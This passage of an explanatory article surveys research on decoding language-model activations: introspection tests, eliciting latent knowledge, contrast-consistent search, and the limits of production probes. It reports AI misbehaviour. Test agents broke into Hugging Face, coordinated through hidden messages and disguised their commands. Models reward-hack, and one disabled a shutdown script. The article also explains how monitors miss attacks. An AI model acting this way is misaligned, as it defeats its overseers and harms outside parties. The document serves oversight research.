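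Naming the concept isn't very strong evidence by itself that a model noticed the added pattern. Adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, so it could name the right concept without having noticed anything. This explanation works less well when the model reports something unusual before the concept has appeared in the text.

A model may also detect a change in its activations but deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied that a concept had been injected, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its activations. The signs weakened in the last layers. When Kulveit added accurate information to the prompt about how AI introspection might work, the model reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It still identified the concepts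 poorly. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was present, roughly a third of the 3.17 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 9) needed to identify the concept every time.

Introspection has no agreed definition even for people, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some researchers consider it an elaborate illusion. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a demanding standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model could infer a high temperature from its erratic writing, but so could any reader. Song and colleagues found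 that models could appear to introspect on their temperature and still fail this standard.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated several of the injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, whatever is happening in their activations. Outside researchers can't examine the most promising models, so Shiller argues that the companies that own them need to show that those models are different.

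### When training changes the report

Training a model not to mention a topic can also make its written reasoning a worse guide to what it has recognised. On 34.5% of MMLU questions, the original Qwen mentioned in its reasoning that it was facing a test question. After Donnelly and colleagues trained it to stop discussing tests, that fell to 17.0%, even though the trained model marked 99.7% of the questions with the symbol. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model recognised fewer tests.

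### When to trust each source

A report deserves more weight when the model has time to reason, the answer is easy to check, and its training did not particularly push it toward one answer. Written reasoning is also useful when it helps produce the action. In the grid experiments described earlier, adding a sentence to the reasoning often changed the model's next move, while editing the probed activations had little effect.

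A reading deserves more weight than the model's report when researchers want to know what the model had recognised at the time, or when the model may have a reason to hide it. But the decoder should first have been accurate on similar cases where researchers knew the answer, including some where the model was mistaken.

When the reading and the report still disagree, the model's next action can often help show which is more accurate. Suppose a coding agent writes that its program will pass the tests, while a probe indicates that it expects a failure. If the agent submits the program immediately, the report is the better guide to what it expected. If it keeps looking for errors in the part that later fails, the probe probably detected something the report left out. If it reruns the tests regardless of what the probe indicates, rerunning them isn't evidence for either.

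## Can a reading be trusted when nobody knows the right answer?

Nearly every check described so far depends on someone knowing the right answer, whether from the rules of a game, a secret the researchers planted, or what happened later. But decoders would be most useful for questions whose answers nobody can check. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

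### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery, and people can see inside only through a camera. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

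Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan for guarding a diamond might put a perfect picture of it in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The predicted video would look fine. But to predict it correctly, the network presumably had to infer that something would cover the camera, so its activations should contain that information. The obvious next step is to train a decoder on those activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

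People have to supply the labels, and they can label only the situations they understand. Two very different decoders fit those labels equally well. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's inferences about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
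|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | safe | safe | safe |
| A thief carries it out in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | none | gone | safe |

The decoders differ only on the case in the last row, which nobody can label reliably. Testing on labelled cases left out of training doesn't help, because people supplied those labels too. If someone labels that case and is fooled, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the better score. Waiting to see what happens works only if someone eventually discovers the theft.

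### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for a situation, however unlikely, in which it would still produce the wrong decoder.

One remedy is to improve the labels. A person tampers with the camera in a way that other people wouldn't notice, then labels the case as tampering. A decoder that simulates an ordinary observer would get it wrong. Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The person tampering uses one of them, and an observer who thinks of only three others sees nothing suspicious. But a decoder could simulate an observer who checks all 100. It would fit every label and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

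Another remedy is to prefer the simpler decoder. This is meant to favour the direct translator, which only has to look up an answer, over the human simulator, which needs a model of how people reason. But the look-up gets harder as the predictor grows, while a person's model of the world stays the same size. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, getting from atoms to "diamond" could take a more complicated procedure than simulating a person. A penalty on complexity would then favour the human simulator for the most capable systems. Limiting the decoder's computing time is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that this would work if the training questions were chosen cleverly enough.

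Researchers could also check whether the decoder's answers are consistent. If two situations are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a decoder that reports tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious. However, a decoder could learn to simulate a person checking for inconsistencies and give answers that pass the check.

These counterexamples show only that the remedies could fail, and ordinary training might well find the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues insist on a solution that works even in the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could stop working on much more capable ones before anyone has time to develop another. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%.

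### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels favour the human simulator, it makes sense to try doing without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which instead uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text ending in "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one ending in "No" (*x*⁻), and recorded a language model's activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe *p*, which returns the probability that a text is true, to minimise the average of

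[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the other term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation used the labels for this one choice.

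Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This reduced one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% accuracy to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A decoder of a model's knowledge should stay accurate when the model's answers get worse, as CCS did here. But most of the other models weren't misled by the wrong answers, so this couldn't be tested on them.

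### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this loss perfectly. Suppose we add "banana" or "shed" to each of four questions, regardless of the right answer. The table gives the outputs of two probes, with *p*(*x*⁺) before *p*(*x*⁻).

| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe | Banana probe |
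|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats birds? | No | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is ice cold? | Yes | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is ice hot? | No | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe gives one text a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, so both terms of the loss are zero for each probe. Yet the banana probe answers only half of the questions correctly.

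Both texts of a pair contain the same added word, so the banana probe has to detect a combination of that word and the final "Yes" or "No". Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the final word alone, but not of this combination. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can detect the combination or that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

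Researchers added one of two words at random to prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative, and the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, many identified the added word 100% of the time. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

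The effect can be harder to notice. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her answer to the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies but were accurate on other topics. Someone who checked such a probe only on other topics would have missed the errors.

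A probe trained with labels did well in all these experiments, so the right answers were in the activations. CCS failed because its loss doesn't favour the right answers over other prominent features. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when Alice's opinion was stated, a probe could have been detecting only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places. The experiments therefore don't prove that the probes decoded her beliefs.

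### Can the method be repaired?

Burns argues that only a few features are likely to behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

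*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distracting features before training. The method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts the averages within each one. If the clusters correspond to "banana" and "shed", this removes the combination that the banana probe relies on. But if they correspond to right and wrong answers, it removes the information about which answers are right. Without labels, it is hard to tell which has happened.

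*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS often works despite the proof. On five datasets where CCS did well, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of its two terms. Probes trained with the term that penalises indecision reached 81% to 100% accuracy, while those trained with the term based on logic reached 60% to 70%. They found that the penalty on indecision pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. When the two texts in a pair differ mainly in whether they are true, truth is often one of those directions.

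Schouten and Bloem instead measure consistency relative to how much the scores vary. Suppose the two texts in a pair score 0.01 and 0.01 along one direction, and 3 and −2.9 along another. The sums are 0.02 and 0.1, so the first direction looks more consistent, but only because the scores hardly vary along it. Relative to the size of the scores, the second is far more consistent. Schouten and Bloem solve for the best directions exactly, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. The solution also indicates whether the pairs isolate a single feature, and on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, they didn't. This can warn of a problem, but it doesn't identify the right feature. The banana probe gives exactly opposite scores to the two texts in each pair, so it would pass the new test too.

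### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Researchers can also train a probe on questions they can answer and hope it works on harder ones. To test this, they need hard questions whose answers they know but keep hidden, and a model that answers some of them wrongly despite having the right information.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 such models by further training each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, 14 + 23 is 37, but a model trained on addition accepts 47 when the prompt contains "Bob", because it was trained to accept sums whose first digit is one too high in those prompts.

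The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that reproduced Bob's answers would have an average AUROC of about 0.53, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe covered 89% of the distance between the two baselines. Probes could therefore still detect the right answer when the model was about to give the wrong one.

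Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on Alice's easy questions. This rule doesn't require knowing the answers to any hard questions.

CCS should have had an advantage here because it can train directly on Bob's hard questions. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Adding the unlabelled questions may have introduced more prominent features, such as which name was in the prompt.

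These results are encouraging, but the diamond problem is harder. Alice's labels rule out Bob's addition rule, because Alice rejects 47 and Bob accepts it. In the diamond problem, no label rules out the human simulator, because it agrees with all of them. The quirky models had also been trained to give the right answers in Alice's prompts, and this training strongly favored keeping the truth in a readable form.

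### Newer tests

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information that they deny having. One model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In all three of the study's settings, the techniques that worked best were ones where the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, which often revealed the secret. These techniques don't require reading activations. This is a reason to try simple methods first, though they may work less well when the information is stored in a form the model can't put into words.

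Newer methods that work without labels use more than negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a whole set of examples so that the labels don't contradict one another and the model can predict each one from the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed when the model's initial expectations closely approximate the process that generated the data. But that condition is hard to check on questions nobody can answer.

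Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether such methods survive conditions closer to real use. They compared CCS, prompting methods and probes trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, using two Llama 3.1 models. None was reliable under all three of the following conditions:

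- Some data contained a feature more prominent than truth. When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, most methods instead sorted them by political leaning.
- Some training sets were very unbalanced. In one, 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, as might happen when looking for rare attacks.
- Some questions had no right answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, and the methods were often at least as confident about the opinions.

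In the last test, one method that repeatedly trained on its own guesses ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Combining several probes, or combining CCS with easy labelled examples, only sometimes helped.

The tests used fairly small models that had to answer without reasoning in writing, and didn't include methods that retrain the model. Stronger methods may do better. But Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures only because they knew the right answers. If a company used the same methods to look for harmful actions that people can't recognise, a failure might go unnoticed until it caused serious damage.

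### Concepts without words

Direct translation assumes that the predictor's concepts can be matched to human ones. In an easy case, the predictor stores what is at every point in space, and the decoder finds the diamond by searching those points. Christiano and colleagues worry more about predictors whose concepts don't match human ones at all. For example, a system might forecast changes in society using abstractions that never refer to individual people, even though we would want to ask about individuals.

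More labels don't solve this, because many different translations could match every label people give for "the diamond is in the room" and still disagree with each other in unlabeled situations. And if the predictor relies on a distinction people have no word for, nobody can label it. The labels that worked for Othello, by contrast, were the ordinary words "mine" and "yours".

Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the videos best. They could then predict the next video very accurately, but if that picture contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, they still couldn't say whether the diamond was safe. Turning activations into sentences has the same problem, because the sentences have to use human concepts.

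Mismatched concepts may be a smaller problem in practice, because Christiano and colleagues want answers only to plain questions about the physical world, and a system that predicts human language well should have learned what people mean by "diamond". Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether mismatched concepts account for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Does a model trained to imitate text know anything?

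Some researchers think that a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no beliefs of its own, so searching for them is misguided. In their view, the model learns to continue a text as its author would, whether the author is a doctor or an astrologer. Its activations may therefore represent what many different people believe.

Keller and Eisenmann reject the argument that such a simple training objective rules out real cognition. Predicting text can require tracking facts that a character doesn't know. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them while she is out. To predict what happens next, a model needs to represent both where Anna thinks the keys are and where they really are.

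Keller and Eisenmann review tests of whether models can distinguish facts from beliefs. In one, GPT-4 solved about as many newly written stories about false beliefs as six-year-old children do. In another, GPT-3.5 passed a standard story about a bag with a misleading label but failed when the bag was transparent and the character could see inside. The models apparently made the distinction in some stories, but not reliably.

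When most people share a misconception, a model trained to predict their writing gets a better score by repeating it. This training rewards the model for representing the truth only where the truth affects the text. On a question that nobody has answered, the model's activations may contain nothing more than popular opinion. Further training on problems with checkable answers strengthens the incentive to be accurate, at least on similar problems.

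Farquhar and colleagues focus on whatever in a language model makes its predictions consistently successful, and set aside whether the model has beliefs. Christiano and colleagues similarly look for a feature of the computation that improves the model's predictions because it tracks a fact. A model can have such a feature without having a point of view of its own, and researchers can test for the feature with an intervention.

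It may be better to check whether something is covering the camera than whether the diamond is gone. Once a perfect picture covers the camera, the video will look the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so the predictor may not represent the theft at all. But it has to represent the picture to predict the video correctly, so a decoder is more likely to detect the picture than the theft.

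## Why is reading harder in large AI systems?

A single run of a coding agent produces billions of internal numbers. In the runs that Silva and colleagues collected, the median length is about 36,000 tokens, and the models have 40 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. One attempt at one task therefore gives

36,000 × 40 × 2,048 ≈ 2.9 billion numbers.

At two bytes per number, that is about 6 gigabytes. If the median run is typical, all 22,714 runs would take up more than 100 terabytes, even though both models are small by current standards. The researchers therefore stored only a small sample.

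Finding a concept in this much data is hard when nobody knows what it looks like or where it is, although a probe with a fixed target can search the data quickly. The median run contains 1.44 million activations (36,000 × 40). If a test for a concept gave a false match once in a thousand activations, the median run would produce about 1,440 false matches. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible values each, and a program can compute the correct value of every square. Nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in a coding agent, and some of the agent's concepts may have no human equivalent.

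### Many features in the same numbers

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, lists superposition among the obstacles to fully understanding a network. In superposition, a network represents more features than there are numbers in an activation. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers but must represent three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so we can tell that the feature is A. If all three are present, their directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is present. The scheme works only if few features are present at once.

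With 2,048 numbers there is much more room. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, where 1 means the same direction. If *m* other features are present at equal strength, their combined interference with one reading is typically about

√(*m* / 2048).

This is 0.1 for 20 features, which hardly matters next to a signal of 1, but about 0.5 for 500 features, which is enough to hide a weak feature or make an absent one seem present.

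Training a probe on labelled examples reduces the interference, because the probe can learn weights that cancel out the other features. But it can only learn to cancel features that occur in its training examples, so in real use an unfamiliar feature may overlap with the probe's direction and raise or lower its score.

Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the features that superposition mixes together. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on this method and then reduced its work on it. The separated features never added up exactly to the original activation, and the team saw no sign that the remaining error would disappear. Probes built on the separated features also mostly did no better on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's expectations. The team still considers the method useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

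### Variables that no single direction captures

Some variables lie along a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. A linear probe that reads the point's height gives the same value for 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock. A second probe for the horizontal position would tell them apart, but researchers would have to know the variable is circular to think of combining the two. Interventions can also go wrong, because moving the point in a straight line from 3 towards 9 takes it through the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any time.

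Information can also be spread over many positions in the text, as it may have been in the stories about seven boxes. An agent that read a file 20,000 tokens ago may have nothing about the file in its current activation but still be able to retrieve the contents when it needs them.

Google DeepMind also mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. If deleting a state doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the agent may not have been using it, or another part may have taken over.

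### State outside the network

An agent may store part of its picture of the world outside its activations. For example, a coding agent can write a to-do list in a file, work on something else, and read the list again 40 steps later. In between, its activations only need to represent that the file exists.

In an extreme case, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents had begun leaving notes for each other in May, in a shared service for installing software. One of the first was "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In July, agents started putting messages in the names of directories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts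 about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents whose runs were sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The group's plan was therefore spread across many runs and a message board, so a perfect reading of any one agent would have recovered only part of it. The messages could also outlast an agent's memory. Some agents tried to trigger a reset that would have restored their memory to an earlier state but left their messages on the board.

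Some of the information the agents shared was false. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't built such a check. A mistaken expectation like this would be a good test of a decoder, but an agent that hadn't read the relevant messages may not have had it. Researchers would therefore also need to know what each agent had read and when.

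### From the laboratory to real use

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how probes fail outside the laboratory in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or in the middle of very long stretches of ordinary code.

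| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

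The average fails because ordinary text dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores 0. If the request takes up 100 of a prompt's 200 tokens, the average is 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, roughly the length of the ordinary long prompts in the test, the same request gives an average of about 0.001.

Using only the highest-scoring tokens prevents dilution but gives the probe far more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 59% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average is a compromise, since one odd token is no longer enough to trigger an alarm. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

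The new probe with the ten-token window still missed 42% of the harmful requests that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when used to classify the same prompts.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that even a high score on the right kind of data can be misleading. A probe predicted whether a small language-model agent, Qwen2.5-7B, would follow instructions planted in its tool outputs. The agent attempted each case ten times. The probe's AUROC over all attempts was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

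Suppose, for example, that there are 100 safe runs, and every unsafe run scores higher than 92 of them but lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92. But a 5% limit on false alarms allows only five, so the threshold must be above at least three of those eight safe runs, and therefore above every unsafe run.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of causing one, ten attempts have a 40% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Gao set the thresholds per case to allow for this, but thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao considers the evidence insufficient because the test included fewer than the planned minimum of 40 unsafe cases. On two other datasets, probes that also used the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% false-alarm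 setting.

Choosing a reliable threshold also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, researchers need at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. Ten attempts at the same task count as only one case because they aren't independent.

The number of training examples a probe needs depends on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the number of generated examples from 590 to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.033 on any test of whether a situation was high-stakes. The same cut lowered it by 0.16 to 0.18 on some tests about instructions.

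Deception may be too varied for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception in Gemma 2 9B, but the probe trained on a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. The paper does not settle whether such probes work on agents that plan and use tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested this on recorded agent runs and found that probes could distinguish deceptive behaviour, but caught a limited share of it at a low false-alarm rate. Training can also change a model in ways that make readings fail to capture what they are meant to measure.

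### What narrow probes can do

Despite these problems, companies already use probes on large models, mainly because they cost so little. The model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 numbers per layer, takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

The model uses about 54 billion operations, by the usual estimate of two per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

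Google uses probes in Gemini to detect cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. This had a lower error rate than either one alone, although the error bars were wide.

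*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so it can combine clues from across a conversation. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' runs, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a separate set of data. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test runs and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

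The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written description of what to look for. On single requests outside an agent's run, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The probe also did worse on real user data than on the generated examples.

Running the probe on an extra processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Without the extra processor, output speed fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the probe's score before releasing each token, not from calculating the score.

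These probes detect misuse by people. *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in September 2026, describes probes for a model's own cheating. Reward hacking means satisfying the test or score for a task without doing what the designers wanted. Across three open models and three sets of tasks, the share of runs in which Goodfire found reward hacking ranged from 50% to 96%. This includes cases where the model copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself.

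To find the signal, the researchers subtracted the average activation for one group of simple code examples from the average for another. They then searched internet text for passages that activated the resulting direction most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Goodfire reports that probes for the signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch some cheating that language models miss when they read the agent's reasoning.

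As the passage about speed tests shows, the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, which a model may also represent when it describes someone else's cheating or tries to prevent it. To show that the direction reflects the agent's own conduct, researchers need runs in which the topic comes up but the agent works honestly.

A narrow direction can also be useful for an intervention. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and it didn't misbehave in any of them. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers pushed its activations away from this suspicion, it misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios in most versions of the experiment, and in 8% or 9% at most. Pushing them in random directions had no such effect.

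These signals fall far short of a world model. A perfect cheating probe would have given one number for each moment of the agents' work before the Hugging Face intrusion, which might have warned people early. But it wouldn't have revealed that the agents expected a scorer to check their transcripts, or that they hoped to learn how the scorer worked by breaking into another company. To reveal that, a decoder would have to recover what the agent expected to happen, who or what the expectation was about, and how the agent thought its actions would change the result.

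### Will the methods improve with scale?

Google DeepMind's team is doubtful about the more ambitious goals and wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long written reasoning and agents in complex environments. Each tool call adds information from outside the network, and each token the model writes is chosen partly at random and affects everything after it. An explanation of one pass through the network therefore covers only a small part of what the agent does.

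*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of the researchers' own studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Methods using activations needed a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that the shutdown did, the model always complied.

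The argument for training models to translate activations into sentences is that such translators can improve with more computing power. Much of their training needs no human labels, so researchers can use as much text as their computing budget allows. A translator that starts as a copy of the model it reads should also become more capable as models do. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious hope as a method that can flexibly explain activations in ordinary language. Such a method could let developers catch unsafe behaviour even if models' written reasoning became unreadable.

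So far, little evidence suggests that translators improve in this way. In the test with shuffled facts about invented people, the translator for Claude Haiku 3.5 did better than those for the open models. That fits the optimistic view, but the models differ in more than size. A better test would teach the same facts to a series of models that differ only in size and measure how many the translator recovers beyond what can be inferred from the text.

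Oldfield and colleagues tested how much a model's original activations help monitors predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction changed the model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original conversation. Others used activations from the same model as it read a paraphrase, a reformatted copy, or the same conversation introduced as a recording. The original activations always worked best, but their average lead over the strongest alternative was at most 0.014 AUROC. Most of the information the monitors needed was therefore also in the activations the model produced when it reread the conversation in another form.

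The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. In those cases, the meaning of the text is a poor guide to what the model will do, so the average may understate how much activations help when they matter most. The models also had to answer with a single token and no written reasoning, which is very different from a long agent run.

Goodfire is more optimistic. In an essay Henry cites, the company claims that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters can now be understood. But the figures come from preliminary audits, and the only example from a model that large shows just a hand-picked part of it. Even if the claim holds up, knowing what each neuron responds to isn't the same as knowing what an agent expects to happen next.

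Some critics think Google DeepMind's approach is too cautious. In the discussion of the team's post, one argues that wanting results within ten years steers researchers away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep working on basic questions. Later results suggest that the team was right to expect simple probes to be useful in practice, but it's still unclear how far translators can go.

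### Who can read the activations?

To read a model's activations, researchers need to run the model or have someone run it for them. In principle, anyone can run an open model, but Henry points out that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes a lot of computing power. The companies behind closed models usually let outsiders see only the text.

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had unusually good access. Two METR employees and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' full written reasoning. But according to METR, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after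 the incident.

The investigators therefore relied on what the agents had written and done. Because there was so much text, they had other AI agents do most of the analysis, and these agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised which command it was running. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

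Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have been enough to stop the intrusion, without reading their activations. In a passage Henry quotes, OpenAI states that its current system for this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Activations would have been more useful afterwards, for checking whether the agents' explanations matched what they had expected at the time.

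Investigators may not need stored activations for this. Oldfield and colleagues recreated them by running the same text through the model again, and their monitors worked almost as well. A company could keep the model and complete transcripts, and let investigators compute only the activations they need. But most of the transcripts METR received were missing a small amount of the agent's activity. Each activation depends on the text before it, so activations recomputed from an incomplete transcript might differ from the originals, particularly just after a gap.

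When the model itself isn't available, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its internal activity instead. This could flag suspicious passages, but it would reveal the smaller model's predictions rather than the original model's.
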